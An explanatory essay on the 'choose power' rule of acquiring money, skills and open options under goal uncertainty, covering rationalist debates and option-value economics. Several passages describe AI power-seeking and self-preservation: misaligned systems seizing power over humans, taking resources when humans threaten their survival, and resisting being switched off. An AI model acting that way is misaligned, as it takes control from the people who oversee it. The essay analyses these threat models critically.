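# "Choose power": acquiring resources and options when goals are uncertain

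## What it means to choose power when goals are uncertain

The choose-power rule is a rule of thumb that people who do not know what they will want should acquire things that are useful for almost any goal, such as money, skill, influence and open options. It appears in career advice and moral philosophy, and people who study the dangers of artificial intelligence use a close relative of it to forecast how machines with unknown goals will behave. For example, suppose a traveller has £300 to spare the night before a flight, but the friend who booked it will not name the destination until they reach the gate. She can buy ski boots or keep the money. Under this rule, she would keep the money, because she can use it almost anywhere, while the boots are useful only if she goes skiing.

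If the plane goes to the Alps, the boots are ideal, but the cash is nearly as good because she can rent boots there. If it goes to Crete, the boots are useless, and she can spend the cash on a snorkel and a boat trip. She should keep the cash unless she has strong reason to expect snow.

For her, the boots and the cash are both instrumental goals, things a person wants because they help to reach another goal. A final goal (many writers say "terminal value") is something a person wants for its own sake, and a good week away may be one for her. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, illustrates the difference with a drive to the supermarket. Someone wants chocolate, so he wants to get to the shop, so he wants to get into the car, so he puts his car keys in his pocket. Then the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate at the shop. He takes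 the keys back out, because none of these steps will now get him chocolate. He also wouldn't get into a locked car by tearing off the door with a steam shovel, because he wanted to get into the car only as a step that usually leads to chocolate, and getting in this way does not.

Power here means the ability to bring about whichever of a wide range of outcomes one turns out to want. The cash gives the traveller more power than the boots do. Optionality is a narrower notion that means having several courses of action still open. The two usually go together, but a traveller with tickets to five nearly identical ski resorts has plenty of options and not much power, since all five lead to about the same week. Open options are valuable because they let one choose later, after learning more, and the extra expected value this adds is called option value.

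The traveller in this story may be sure of her goals. She may know exactly what she enjoys in the mountains and what she enjoys by the sea, and not know only where the plane will land. *Robustness and Resource Control* (Levinstein and Rushing, 2023) describes a similar case. Two people who both know what they want are on their way to an airport, and only one of them has money for a taxi if the bus breaks down. She is more powerful because she can still get there when things go wrong.

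Removing the friend from the story turns it into a case of goal uncertainty, which means not knowing a final goal. The traveller has an open ticket and cannot tell whether she wants to ski, swim or spend the week with her aunt in Leeds, so her uncertainty is about herself. Such uncertainty is common if Yudkowsky is right that people do not know their own values and can discover them only through a search prone to error. Carrying cash looks as sensible as it did before, so a destination can stand in for a final goal. But the first traveller's friend was always going to name the destination at the gate, whereas the second traveller may never find out what she wants, in which case she may carry the money around all week and bring it home.

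### Advice, prediction and value

The reasoning about cash and boots supports advising the traveller to keep the money if she herself does not know where she wants to go.

A neighbour who sees a woman leave with a suitcase, but doesn't know where she is going, can predict that she is probably carrying cash, because cash is useful nearly everywhere. The uncertainty behind this prediction is the neighbour's, since she may have known her destination for months. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes the general form of the inference: an observer who is totally ignorant of an agent's final goals can still predict some of its instrumental goals, provided that the agent is at least minimally rational about means and that some means serve a very wide range of ends. The thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same instrumental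 goals is called instrumental convergence, and its most quoted statement is Nick Bostrom's.

Levinstein and Rushing define "goal agnostic" power as how likely an agent is to get what it wants, as judged by an observer who does not know what that is. If a neighbour learns that a traveller is going to a monastery where money buys nothing, the traveller becomes less powerful in this sense, even though she has as much money as before. The concept is useful for forecasting, but it depends partly on what the forecaster knows.

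The third claim is about value. The blogger Roko proposed that people should adopt as final goals the things that a large majority of agents would pursue as means. On a view like this, power would be good in itself, whatever anyone did with it, and the traveller should want a full wallet for its own sake.

The advice to keep cash when undecided can be sound even if the prediction that travellers will choose cash is wrong. These claims are easy to confuse because they all involve the same facts about cash. Suppose there are three possible destinations, a ski slope, a reef and a mountain trail, and each has a piece of equipment that is more useful than cash there but useless at the other two. An undecided traveller should keep her money, because she needs something that works tolerably well in all three places and cash is second best everywhere. A traveller who knows where she is going needs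 only the best thing for that place, so she should buy the equipment. If the neighbour believes that most people with suitcases know their destination, he should therefore bet against cash, even though he is as ignorant of the destination as the undecided traveller is.

It can also be correct to predict that most travellers will keep their money, yet wrong to advise an undecided traveller to do so. Suppose she can keep £300 or spend it on boots, and has ten equally likely destinations. At seven of them the money would buy slightly better dinners, so a traveller who knew she was going to one of these would keep it. The other three are glacier huts with no shop, where a guest without boots spends the week indoors. The neighbour who bets that an informed traveller will keep the cash will be right seven times in ten. But a traveller who hasn't yet chosen should buy the boots, because without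 them she could lose the whole holiday, and buying them would deprive her of a few better dinners at most. Good advice therefore depends on how much is at stake under each goal, as well as on how many goals something is useful for.

The prediction can also fail because an agent may not do what would help it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that something would help with a wide range of goals from the claim that a wide range of agents would pursue it. He says that money would help him with many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Likewise, the traveller may notice an envelope of banknotes on the neighbour's kitchen table when she drops off her spare key, and leave it there even though the money would be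 useful at every destination.

Tarsney tentatively offers a partial answer to this. An observer who knows nothing about an agent's preferences has no more reason to expect an aversion to seeking power than an attraction to it, so the two possibilities might cancel out, and the more powerful option would still be the more likely choice. This seems fair, but it applies only to an observer that ignorant. The neighbour has lived next door to the traveller for years, so his best guess about the envelope should draw on what he knows of her.

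Neither the advice nor the prediction gives anyone a reason to value power for its own sake. Yudkowsky's *Invisible Frameworks* (2008), a reply to Roko, illustrates this with a car. Almost any intelligent agent will find it useful to travel from place to place, but someone who made travel a final goal would drive around with no destination. Likewise, the traveller who made cash a final goal would come home with £300 and no holiday, even though the holiday was the only reason for the advice. Yudkowsky adds that most agents would not accept Roko's argument. A machine that wanted only paperclips would travel when that led to paperclips, but learning that other agents also found travel useful would give it no reason to want travel as well as paperclips.

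The inference fails in the other direction too. A miser who wants money for its own sake already knows her final goal, so she doesn't need a rule for people who don't know theirs. A neighbour who meets one miser also learns very little about what travellers in general will carry.

Options may still have value in themselves. Some liberal thinkers hold that freedom of choice is good whatever people choose with it, and this view need not depend on claims about instrumental goals. *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* challenges the view by proving that a set of conditions cannot all hold together, after arguing that each would be hard to deny if freedom of choice were valuable in itself. The paper's measure of how much freedom a set of options offers excludes any further freedom that one of the options might bring about in the future. But the traveller's reason to keep her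 cash is almost entirely what it will let her choose later, so a successful defence of freedom as valuable in itself would still be a different argument from the one for keeping the money.

### Ability, and power over other people

In everyday speech, "power" often means control over other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) describes a long disagreement between theorists who define power as the ability to do something (power-to) and those who define it as getting other people to do what one wants (power-over). Thomas Hobbes takes the first view, defining a person's power as the "present means" to obtain some future apparent good. Hanna Pitkin supports this view by pointing out that the word is related to the French *pouvoir*, to be able. Max Weber takes the second view, defining power as the probability that someone in a social relationship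 can carry out his own will despite resistance. Robert Dahl similarly holds that one person has power over another to the extent that he can get the other to do something he would not otherwise do. Some theorists treat power-over as one kind of power-to, while Pitkin and Thomas Wartenberg think the two concepts are fundamentally different and that a single account of both is a mistake.

The traveller's £300 is an ability, and at most destinations she can use it without making anyone worse off. But suppose a storm closes the airport and she pays £300 for the last hotel room, so the family behind her sleeps on the terminal floor. The money still gets her what she wants, but using it leaves the family worse off.

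Tarsney uses an example to show that a person can have power without taking it from others. Some friends are ordering a pizza together. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so deferential that if any one of them proposed other toppings, the rest would agree. Each friend can therefore bring about any pizza on the menu. In the sense of ability, each has absolute power over the outcome, and nobody has lost any. If the friends instead want different toppings and will not give way, one person's power to get the pizza she wants depends on the others lacking the power to stop her. Seeking power then means, at least in part, taking it from somebody else.

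Definitions of power-seeking often don't distinguish between ability and power over other people. The forum LessWrong's *Power Seeking (AI)* page describes power-seeking as an attempt to gain more general ability to control one's environment. Most environments include other people, so this can cover power over them, even though it reads like a definition of ability.

The choose-power rule, as advice, and the neighbour's prediction both need only the first sense of power. Savings, good health and a second language let a person do more without requiring that anyone else be able to do less. The proposal to value power for its own sake depends heavily on which sense its defender means. Marcello, commenting on the exchange between Yudkowsky and Roko, observed that destroying every agent with different aims would seem useful for a great many goals, so Roko's standard would apparently count it as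 something to want for its own sake. Another commenter objected that the project only looks useful if one ignores the effort and losses involved. That objection holds for most agents, but not for one strong enough to do it with little of either.

The argument that power-seeking AI will cause a catastrophe does depend on AI seeking power over people. In Joe Carlsmith's version, which Thorstad examines, some AI systems with goals their makers did not intend will seek power over humans in high-impact ways, and the problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost control. An AI system that merely kept its options open would not satisfy those premises. Thorstad adds that the amount of power matters as well as the kind. Most people want a salary, far fewer would rob a bank for money, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world, partly because the idea does not appeal to most people.

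Levinstein and Rushing think the danger lies in resource control, which they define as the ability to allocate or withhold things that matter to humanity, including other people's labour and decisions. This would include control of all the iron on Earth but not of a moon of Jupiter. They doubt that this kind of power is as useful for every purpose as the argument suggests. The President of the United States has more of it than anyone, but being president would hinder someone who wanted to play professional baseball or stay out of the newspapers. They note that most people would accept an easy $10 million, while many would go out of their way to avoid becoming president.

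They are therefore agnostic in general about whether an advanced AI system would try to take control of such resources. It would have a strong reason to do so if it saw humans as a threat to its survival or needed large quantities of a raw material that people also need. In 2023, they estimated a 25% chance that an advanced system would pursue power in a way that threatened humanity's existence.

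## How the rule took shape in rationalist writing

Eliezer Yudkowsky arrived at a version of the choose-power rule as a teenager and concluded from it that humanity should build superhuman AI as soon as possible. He later became the central writer of the rationalist movement, a community interested in clear reasoning that formed around the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. In November 1996, Yudkowsky (1996) announced a web page with an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to reach the Singularity, the arrival of minds smarter than human ones, as fast as possible. He called it interim because he did not claim to know what life was for and wanted something to do in the meantime.

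He explained the idea to a general audience in *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life* (1999), which he updated the following year. He wrote that humanity's role was to become or create its successors. Technology is a product of intelligence, so people who use technology to make themselves smarter will be better at making the next improvement, and their successors will be better still. He thought only knowledge and culture separated an internet executive from a hunter-gatherer, since human brains had not changed in fifty thousand years. Once people could improve the brain or build a better one, he expected each stage would produce the next within perhaps months or even days.

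This helps explain why Yudkowsky chose intelligence over money or influence. The traveller can use cash wherever she goes, but it doesn't help her decide where to go. Greater intelligence might help her both choose a destination and reach it, and it could also be used to create more intelligence. "Whatever the ultimate ends of existence, we might live to see them," he wrote.

### From no goals to superintelligence

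Yudkowsky (1998) set out the steps of the argument in a December email replying to Alejandro Dubrovsky, who had asked what chain of logic led him to seek the Singularity. He started with an agent that has no goals. He reasoned that either every goal has a value of zero or at least one does not. If every goal does, nothing the agent does makes a difference, so this possibility cannot favour one choice over another. The agent can therefore ignore it and act as if something mattered.

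Suppose that at least one goal has value with probability p, and that in that case option A would be worth a and option B would be worth b. If nothing has value, both options are worth zero. The expected value of an option is the average of its value in each case, weighted by probability. This is p × a + (1 − p) × 0 for A and p × b + (1 − p) × 0 for B, a difference of p × (a − b). Changing p changes the size of the difference, but if a is greater than b, A is better for any p above zero. Yudkowsky could therefore leave p unknown. He added that this did not prove that anything mattered.

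So far the calculation doesn't favor any action, because a and b depend on which goal has value. Building a hospital is better than building a bomb if pleasure is good, but the bomb may be better if suffering is good. In his third step, Yudkowsky tried to get around this by finding something that would help with any goal. He settled on superintelligence because he thought it could work out what life was for and would then do what was right. At least, he could see no other way to find out, and nothing else for a superintelligence to do.

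The first reason is a case of the choose-power rule, since an ability to find things out is useful for almost any goal. But the second has no counterpart in the traveller's story. She keeps her £300 and spends it herself once she knows where she is, whereas Yudkowsky's plan was more like giving the money to a brilliant stranger to book her holiday, which works only if he wants her to enjoy it. Similarly, a superintelligence that acts on its own goals is a general-purpose resource for other people only if those goals happen to be the right ones, so the plan depended almost entirely on his second reason.

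Yudkowsky also assumed that moral questions have real answers, which are the same for every observer and independent of anyone's opinion. He argued that if they didn't, nothing would make it wrong for him to do whatever he wanted, and he wanted to act as if they did. This argument may justify his behaviour to himself, but by the same reasoning everyone else could also do whatever they wanted, including people who want to stop him.

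In the FAQ he applied the argument to machines, and claimed that an AI with a "blank-slate goal system" could reason its way to a goal. Many years later, an admirer of the argument posted *Real meaning of life has been found* on LessWrong to look for others who still agreed with it. One commenter compared the argument to instrumental convergence, because causing a Singularity would make it easier to achieve any goal or to discover what one's goals were. But the commenter asked why an AI with no goals would carry out the calculation, and argued that even if its only goal were to finish the calculation, learning that another goal was worth more would give it no motive to adopt that goal.

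This objection seems right about machines, but it has less force against the young Yudkowsky, who wanted to do the right thing and did not know what it was. His term "blank slate" described his situation poorly, because a person who worries about the meaning of life already has at least one goal.

### Where the argument broke down

Yudkowsky gave up the argument after noticing what looked like a small gap in it. In *That Tiny Note of Discord* (2008), he recalls thinking in 2000 that he had proved building a superintelligence was the right thing to do if anything was, and so nobody could have a legitimate reason to fight over it. Then it occurred to him that some people might prefer that an AI not kill them, even if life was meaningless.

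Yudkowsky could answer that if life is meaningless, then nothing is right, so it is not right to respect people's preferences either. But he saw that this would not satisfy people who cared what happened to them even in a meaningless world. They would have a motive to oppose his project and support one that would protect them. He thought in particular of Brian Atkins, who was funding his institute and would probably prefer not to die, whether or not life had meaning. Yudkowsky didn't want to accept help from someone who might have reason to regret giving it.

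For Atkins, the case in which nothing has value no longer contributes zero to every option, as it did in the earlier calculation. Suppose that building the superintelligence is better than not building it by 10 units if something is truly right, but worse by 100 units if nothing is, because it would then kill people who wanted to live. If p is the probability that something is truly right, building it has the higher expected value only if 10 × p is greater than 100 × (1 − p), which requires p to be above about 91%. The decision therefore depends on p, and Yudkowsky had no estimate of it.

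Anyone who objects that the two figures are not comparable, because one measures what is truly right and the other only what people want, has to explain why people should ignore what they want whenever they are unsure whether it is truly right. Yudkowsky's argument did not explain this. He instead began to think about how to write a fallback morality into an AI, in case superintelligences did not produce their own motivations from pure logic. By his account, what he learned from working on the details was worth more than his original reasons for doing so.

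Yudkowsky describes a deeper problem in *Could Anything Be Right?* (2008). In 1999 he believed that he knew nothing about morality, not even whether it required exterminating the human species. He expected a superintelligence to find the answer because it would be so good at reasoning. But a machine has to reason by some particular procedure, and a programmer who knows nothing about morality has no grounds for thinking that one procedure is more likely to discover it than another. He also could not recognise the right answer if the machine printed it. In *The Meaning of Right* (2008), he adds that someone so ignorant could not even rule out "Do whatever Emperor Ming says" as the whole of morality, because ruling it out would require knowing something about morality.

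A commenter on the first of these essays replied that morality might be entirely unknown, at least for a while, and that the moral intuitions people get from evolution are as arbitrary as a commandment to murder carved on a stone tablet. He may be right on both points, but the plan to build a superintelligence and ask it what is moral would still fail, because people with no information about morality would have no information about which machine to build.

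The same difficulty limits the choose-power rule. For every goal that money serves, one can describe an opposite goal that it harms equally, such as arriving with empty pockets. If the traveller thought each pair equally likely and had to decide everything tonight, the £300 would be worth nothing to her on average. She has reason to keep it because she can wait until she reaches the gate to decide. If she discovers there that she wants empty pockets, she can give the money away, but she could not buy a snorkel without it. Keeping the money therefore helps only if she can discover what she wants. Yudkowsky allows that it makes sense to say "I don't know what morality is, but I'll know it when I see it", because something already in the speaker's brain can recognise it. An undecided traveller has this ability, as does a student who cannot choose a career. Yudkowsky's imagined superintelligence,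 which he later called a "ghost of perfect emptiness", had nothing in it that could do the recognising.

### How means get their value

In January 2002, Yudkowsky told a correspondent that newer work had made the FAQ "a bit obsolete". That work was *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), a long study of how to design a benevolent AI, written when he no longer expected AI to become benevolent by itself. It calls an instrumental goal a "subgoal", and a subgoal is convergent if many different final goals lead to it. In a sentence that a reader quoted back to him seven years later, it states that convergence does not give a subgoal "magical powers in any specific goal system".

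*The Meaning of Right* explains how value passes backward from a goal along the chain of causes that leads to it. In its example, a train is heading for a child on the tracks, and flipping a switch will stop it. If someone should flip the switch, then he should pull a string that flips the switch, and he should press a button that pulls the string. Each step has value only because of the step that follows it, and the chain ends with the child's life. The driver in the 2007 essay followed the same logic when he took his car keys back out of his pocket because the chocolate he wanted was gone.

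Yudkowsky then describes a simple planning machine that works this way. It searches forward from its possible actions and labels every situation it could reach. It also searches backward from situations in which the child lives and labels every situation that leads to one of them. When a situation has both labels, the machine has a plan.

An agent that doesn't know its final goal can work out what it could reach, but it has no starting point for the backward search. Under the choose-power rule, such an agent prefers actions from which it could still reach many different situations, so that it will have a path to its goal if it ever learns what the goal is.

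A chain of reasons justifies nothing unless it reaches something valuable in itself. Yudkowsky gives the example of a stranger who demands a wallet because he will then have the money in it, and says he ought to have that money. Someone who accepts this without asking why would hand over the wallet. People can also go wrong by continuing to give reasons for too long. When asked why a child should live, some answer that the child might grow up to be a useful trading partner or a great scientist, which only raises the question of why trade or science matters.

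### Roko's universal instrumental values

Roko proposed turning widely useful means, such as creativity, into final goals, which he called "universal instrumental values". This offered a way to end the chain. The proposal was attractive because such a list seemed to reflect more than one person's taste. If agents that want entirely different things would all pursue creativity, it appears to have a standing that friendship or music does not. Yudkowsky replied on 22 August 2008 with *Invisible Frameworks*.

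Yudkowsky first objected to the word "universal". No action appeals to every possible mind, because for any button one can imagine a mind that only wants nobody to press it. Roko could claim instead that some actions appeal to a large majority of possible minds, but that majority has no definite meaning until someone decides how much weight each kind of mind should get. Yudkowsky was willing to grant some weighting, and agreed that most minds would then press a button that gave them free energy.

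Yudkowsky also doubted that Roko was following his own rule, which would put driving a car on the list as well. He guessed that Roko would feel uncomfortable with this example and look for a reason to exclude it, although Roko had felt no such discomfort about creativity. If so, Roko was choosing items mostly because people already admire them, with little regard for their usefulness to other minds.

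Yudkowsky's most precise objection is that the proposal counts expected value twice. Suppose a dinner party is worth 10 units to someone who is certain to arrive if he walks and has a 90% chance of arriving if he drives. Walking is worth 10 and driving is worth 9, so he should walk. Now suppose he also values driving for its own sake, at another 9 units, because it is useful. The first 9 units already included all of that usefulness, but driving is now worth 18 to him, so he takes the car even though this makes him more likely to miss the dinner.

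Most of Yudkowsky's essay is about objectivity. He accepted that the question of how many agents pursue something has a single correct answer once the weights and categories are fixed, but so do many other questions. He had earlier invented the Pebblesorters, creatures who care only about making heaps with a prime number of pebbles. They reject a heap of 91 because 91 is 7 times 13, which is true everywhere and always. Roko would ask them why anyone should care whether a heap is prime, and Yudkowsky wanted him to ask the same about whether a means is popular. How much health there is in a place also has a single answer if health is defined precisely, so objectivity in this sense gives no reason to prefer universal instrumental values to ordinary human ones.

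Roko answered that Yudkowsky was setting an impossible standard. As Roko understood it, Yudkowsky would count a moral theory as objectively right only if every possible computer program accepted it. It is easy to write a program that always prints "I disagree", so no theory could pass. Roko thought there were better tests, based on facts about the world, that would single out some systems of value. He proposed calling those systems "objectively canonical" rather than "right".

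The point about the program is correct, but it does little to weaken Yudkowsky's argument, because he did not think morality needs every mind's agreement. In his view, the Pebblesorters are not disagreeing with humans, since they are asking which heaps are prime and humans are asking what is right. Roko had claimed that his own theory was more objective, and Yudkowsky brought up universal agreement to show that Roko's theory didn't have it either.

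After thinking it over, Roko wrote that the criticism was "largely correct". He accepted that finding universality compelling is itself a preference, which a person could reject like any other. He still thought he could probably save the idea of a canonical system of values, "but quite frankly, who cares?" He also said he had never meant anyone to build such values into a powerful AI, for which he favoured the values people already have. He had been trying to state precisely a common theme in transhumanism, the movement to improve human beings through technology. He called this theme "techno-worship", and he now saw Yudkowsky's argument as a criticism of it too.

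### Whose power?

On Roko's own blog, a reader named Carl raised a problem that Yudkowsky's reply had not addressed. A commenter copied the exchange into the discussion of *Invisible Frameworks*. Roko had written that a very large collection of agents would end up agreeing about the right thing to do. Carl disagreed, giving the example of one agent that wants to maximize pleasure in the world and another that wants to maximize suffering. Each would like agents of its own type to become more capable, but neither wants the other to gain anything. Each might even prefer a world in which agents as a whole had less power, if that suited its aims better. Roko replied that he had expressed himself ambiguously and had meant each agent in isolation.

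This correction narrows the claim considerably. Each of the two agents, considered alone, ranks getting power first, but one wants power for those who favor pleasure and the other wants it for those who oppose pleasure, so they compete for it. Even if nearly every agent has reason to seek power for itself, it does not follow that any of them has reason to want power to exist in general, or to be pleased when another agent acquires it.

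Another commenter defended part of Roko's idea by making it conditional, using the example of a car, which increases a person's ability to do both good and harm. If he does more good than harm, and driving increases both in proportion, then it is good that he can drive. The commenter concluded that good and intelligent people should have the power to do a great many things, while the stupid or wicked should have only as much as is safe. This is sensible, but it makes the value of power depend entirely on its owner, which is close to Yudkowsky's view.

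Someone else suspected that Roko was really trying to protect the use of one's own abilities, which is perhaps part of what makes a life good. If people could satisfy every wish instantly and without effort, their lives might seem to lack something. A person who believes this values skill for its own sake, but her reason is what it is like to live by one's own efforts. She would have the same reason even if skill were useless to every other mind in the universe.

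Richard Hollerith, who said he had been thinking about the subject for longer than Roko, had proposed a similar theory called "goal system zero". A commenter summarised it as two activities. The first is to make the process that carries out goals more secure and robust. This would probably mean building enormous computing power and machines that leave Earth in all directions at a large fraction of the speed of light. The second is to improve that process's model of reality, mainly through physics and cosmology. The commenter liked the proposal because ordinary human goals such as happiness seemed to lead to absurd results when pursued far enough. But a civilisation could keep up both activities for ever without using the machines or the knowledge for anything else, whereas someone who saves resources while undecided about their goals expects to use them eventually.

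Tim Tyler, a frequent commenter on these blogs, thought that Roko and Hollerith had found the same thing. He listed "god's utility function" and "Shiva's values" as other names for it, and was pleased that several people had converged on it independently. The phrase "choose power" does not appear in this discussion or in Yudkowsky's 1998 email, so it is probably best treated as a label for an idea that went by many names.

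Tyler used Roko's term but dropped Roko's conclusion. He regarded universal instrumental values as a synonym for the "basic AI drives" that the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had recently described, if one skipped "the whole bit about promoting sub-goals" to final ones. Skipping that step turns the list from advice about what to value into a forecast of what agents will do. Another commenter objected to the forecast, since a highly intelligent AI might make modesty and respect for other beings its central goals. Tyler agreed that not every set of goals would produce the drives, and gave the example of an AI built to switch itself off in 2100, which would not go on growing indefinitely. He claimed that the drives appear unless someone designs the goals to prevent them, and that this is sometimes hard to do. He invited the commenter to try writing a goal that lets people switch an AI off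 without making the AI want to switch itself off.

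## Why options have value to someone who does not yet know their goals

Yudkowsky and Roko argued about whether widely useful means have value, but neither worked out how much an undecided person should give up to get them. By the end of the 1970s, economists had methods for calculating this. They were thinking of planners who did not know what their country would want to produce, and of governments deciding whether to cut down a forest. The same calculation applies to the traveller with an open ticket who does not know whether she wants to ski or swim.

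Suppose she can spend the week skiing or on a beach. If she turns out to want snow, the ski week is worth 10 to her and the beach week 3. If she turns out to want sun, the ski week is worth 2 and the beach week 7. She thinks snow and sun are equally likely. If she has to book tonight, she can only compare averages, which are 6 for skiing and 5 for the beach, so she books the ski week. The beach option then adds no value, because a ticket valid only for the ski resort would also have been worth 6.

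If she can book at the gate instead, and knows by then what she wants, she will get 10 in one case and 7 in the other, so the open ticket is worth 8.5 on average. The extra 2.5 is its option value, and she should be willing to pay up to that much more for it than for a ticket to the ski resort.

To put this generally, let v be the value of an option under a particular goal, and let E stand for the expected value over all the goals she might turn out to have. If she learns her goal before choosing, a set of options is worth E[max v], the expected value of its best member. If she has to choose first, it is worth only max E[v], the value of whichever member has the highest average. The option value is the difference:

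E[max v] − max E[v]

This is never negative, because someone who has learned her goal can always ignore it and take the ski week anyway. It is zero if a single option would be best whatever she learned. Mathematical work on power-seeking uses a quantity similar to E[max v], called average optimal value, which averages over many possible reward functions.

### How much each further option adds

Suppose each option is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1, independently of the others. A single option is then worth 1/2 on average. The values of two options are two random points on a line from 0 to 1. They divide the line into three gaps of equal average length, so the higher value is 2/3 on average. Three options make four gaps, and the highest value averages 3/4. In general, the best of n options is worth n/(n + 1) on average.

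| Number of options | Worth if she learns her goal first | Added by the last option | Worth if she must choose first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 1/12 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 4/5 | 1/20 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 10/11 | 1/110 | 1/2 |

Having three options instead of one is therefore worth 1/4 to someone who will learn her goal before she has to choose, but nothing to someone who won't, because she has no basis for choosing among them.

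The gains shrink quickly. The third option adds half as much as the second, and the tenth adds less than a hundredth. If acquiring each further option subtracts 0.03 from her result, she should stop at five, because the fifth adds about 0.033 and the sixth only about 0.024. Beyond five, each option leaves her worse off on balance, even though it makes her a little more likely to find something she loves.

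How fast the gains shrink depends on what the options are like. Suppose each option has a 1% chance of being worth 100 and is otherwise worth nothing. One option is worth 1 on average, two are worth 1.99 and three are worth about 2.97, so the third adds nearly as much as the first. Somebody looking for a rare perfect match therefore has reason to keep many more options open than somebody choosing among decent hotels. Extra options also add less when the possible values are close together. If every option is sure to be worth between 0.45 and 0.55, having three instead of one adds only 0.025.

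Options also add more value when they are good under different goals. The values of tickets to five nearly identical ski resorts rise and fall together, because if she turns out to hate skiing, she will hate it at all five. Suppose two resorts turn out equally good nine times in ten and have unrelated values the rest of the time. The second ticket can help her only in that tenth of cases, so it adds 1/60 instead of 1/6, and it would add nothing if the two values always matched.

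A choice between two options that suit opposite tastes is worth more than a choice between two unrelated ones. If a beach is worth exactly 1 minus whatever the ski slope is worth, then at least one of them is always worth 1/2 or more, and the better of the two is worth 3/4 on average, the same as the best of three unrelated options.

### Uncertainty about future tastes

In *On Flexibility of Future Preference* (1962), Tjalling Koopmans tried to build this idea into the theory of economic planning. In *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, he described his aim as expressing formally "a present preference for flexibility in future preferences". In the discussion at the same meeting, he imagined a decision maker who gives up some satisfaction now "to leave open more doors in the future". Such a person might build machinery that can make many kinds of goods, even though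 it would not be the cheapest choice if he knew which goods people would want.

For example, a country might have to choose between building a textile mill and a general workshop before it knows whether people will want cloth or tools. The mill is worth 10 if they want cloth and nothing if they want tools. The workshop is worth 8 in either case, because the planners can set it up for the right product once they see the demand. If both outcomes are equally likely, the mill is worth 5 on average, so the workshop is the better choice even though the mill would be worth more if people wanted cloth. But if the planners have to set up the workshop today, they will choose the wrong product half the time. The workshop is then worth only 4 on average, and they should build the mill.

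Koopmans admitted that his speculations "did not carry very far". He thought the idea was hard to formalise but important enough to planning that it justified more work.

In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, David Kreps (1979) began with a person's choices between "opportunity sets", such as menus, from which she will later pick a single item. He proved what those choices imply about her uncertainty. Koopmans had instead begun with a planner who is unsure what people will want, and looked for the choices that would suit the planner.

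Someone who knows her own tastes values a menu only as much as its best item. If she prefers fish to steak, a restaurant that serves both is worth exactly as much to her as one that serves only fish. Kreps dropped this rule, so a person may strictly prefer the restaurant with both dishes to one with only fish and to one with only steak. He kept the weaker rule that a menu is at least as good as any smaller menu made from the same items.

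He also needed the rankings to be consistent with one another. If adding soup to a menu of fish and steak makes it no better in her eyes, then adding soup to a menu of fish, steak and salad must not make that menu better either. Soup adds nothing to the first menu only if she is never in a mood to prefer it to both fish and steak, and having salad available doesn't change that.

Kreps proved that anyone whose rankings of menus meet these conditions behaves as if she were "uncertain about future tastes". We can always find a list of possible future tastes, and a value for each item under each taste, that reproduce her rankings. A menu's score is the value of its best item under each taste, added up over all the tastes, and she prefers menus with higher scores. This is the formula E[max v] again, with each taste's probability multiplied into its values. For example, suppose she ranks a menu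 with only fish and a menu with only steak equally, but prefers a menu with both. Her list might contain two tastes, one in which fish is worth 1 and steak 0, and one in which steak is worth 1 and fish 0. Each single-dish menu then scores 1 and the full menu scores 2.

Because of the words "as if", we can't conclude from her rankings that she is uncertain about her future tastes. She may be sure that she will order the fish and still want steak on the menu, because she values being free to choose. An observer who saw only her rankings would wrongly attribute to her a future taste for steak. The theorem also doesn't establish that she should keep her options open. The argument for doing so comes from comparing E[max v] with max E[v], and it requires that she is truly uncertain and will learn what she wants before she has to choose.

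Kreps's theorem does not identify the list of tastes either, since different lists can produce the same rankings. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) largely removed this ambiguity by showing that the set of possible future preferences is essentially unique when the items on menus can be lotteries. But rankings of menus still cannot separate how likely a taste is from how strong it is. For example, a 90% chance of valuing fish at 1 contributes 0.9 to a menu's expected value, and so does a 10% chance of valuing it at 9.

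This matters to someone deciding how much to pay for her options, because she has to judge both how likely each possible goal is and how much it would matter to her. Ahn and Sarver later showed that the two can be separated by observing what a person picks from the menus as well as how she ranks them. An observer can infer the probability from how often she orders fish, and then the strength from the price she was willing to pay to have it available. An undecided person has not yet made those later choices, so she has to guess.

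Kreps later reinterpreted his model as one of unforeseen contingencies, events that a person can't list in advance. This brings the model closer to describing someone who has no idea what she will want. She might keep £300 in reserve because things come up, without being able to name any of them, and her choices could still fit the formula. Klaus Nehring (1999) combined this kind of uncertainty with ordinary uncertainty about events in the world, and derived the formula from a preference for "more opportunities in expectation". She couldn't use either result to calculate a fair price for the reserve without a list of her possible goals.

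### Choices that cannot be undone

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached the same formula by studying land. Henry's example was a planned ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. A government that leaves a forest standing this year can still build the road next year, but once it builds the road, it can't get the old forest back. The government doesn't yet know what the forest is worth, partly because it doesn't know what people will care about later.

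OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, works through a similar case in which a forest could be cleared for farmland. Keeping the forest permanently brings 320 if it proves very valuable, perhaps because of genetic information in its plants, and 60 if it doesn't. Keeping it for now and clearing it later brings 140 either way. Suppose the two outcomes are equally likely, and that clearing the forest at once would bring 200.

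An official who thinks he must decide today will compare 200 for clearing the forest with an average of 190 for keeping it, and will clear it. But if he waits until he knows what the forest is worth, he can keep it in the good case for 320 and clear it in the bad case for 140, an average of 230, so he should wait. Half the time he will find nothing of value and end up with 140 instead of 200, but waiting will still have been the right decision given what he knew.

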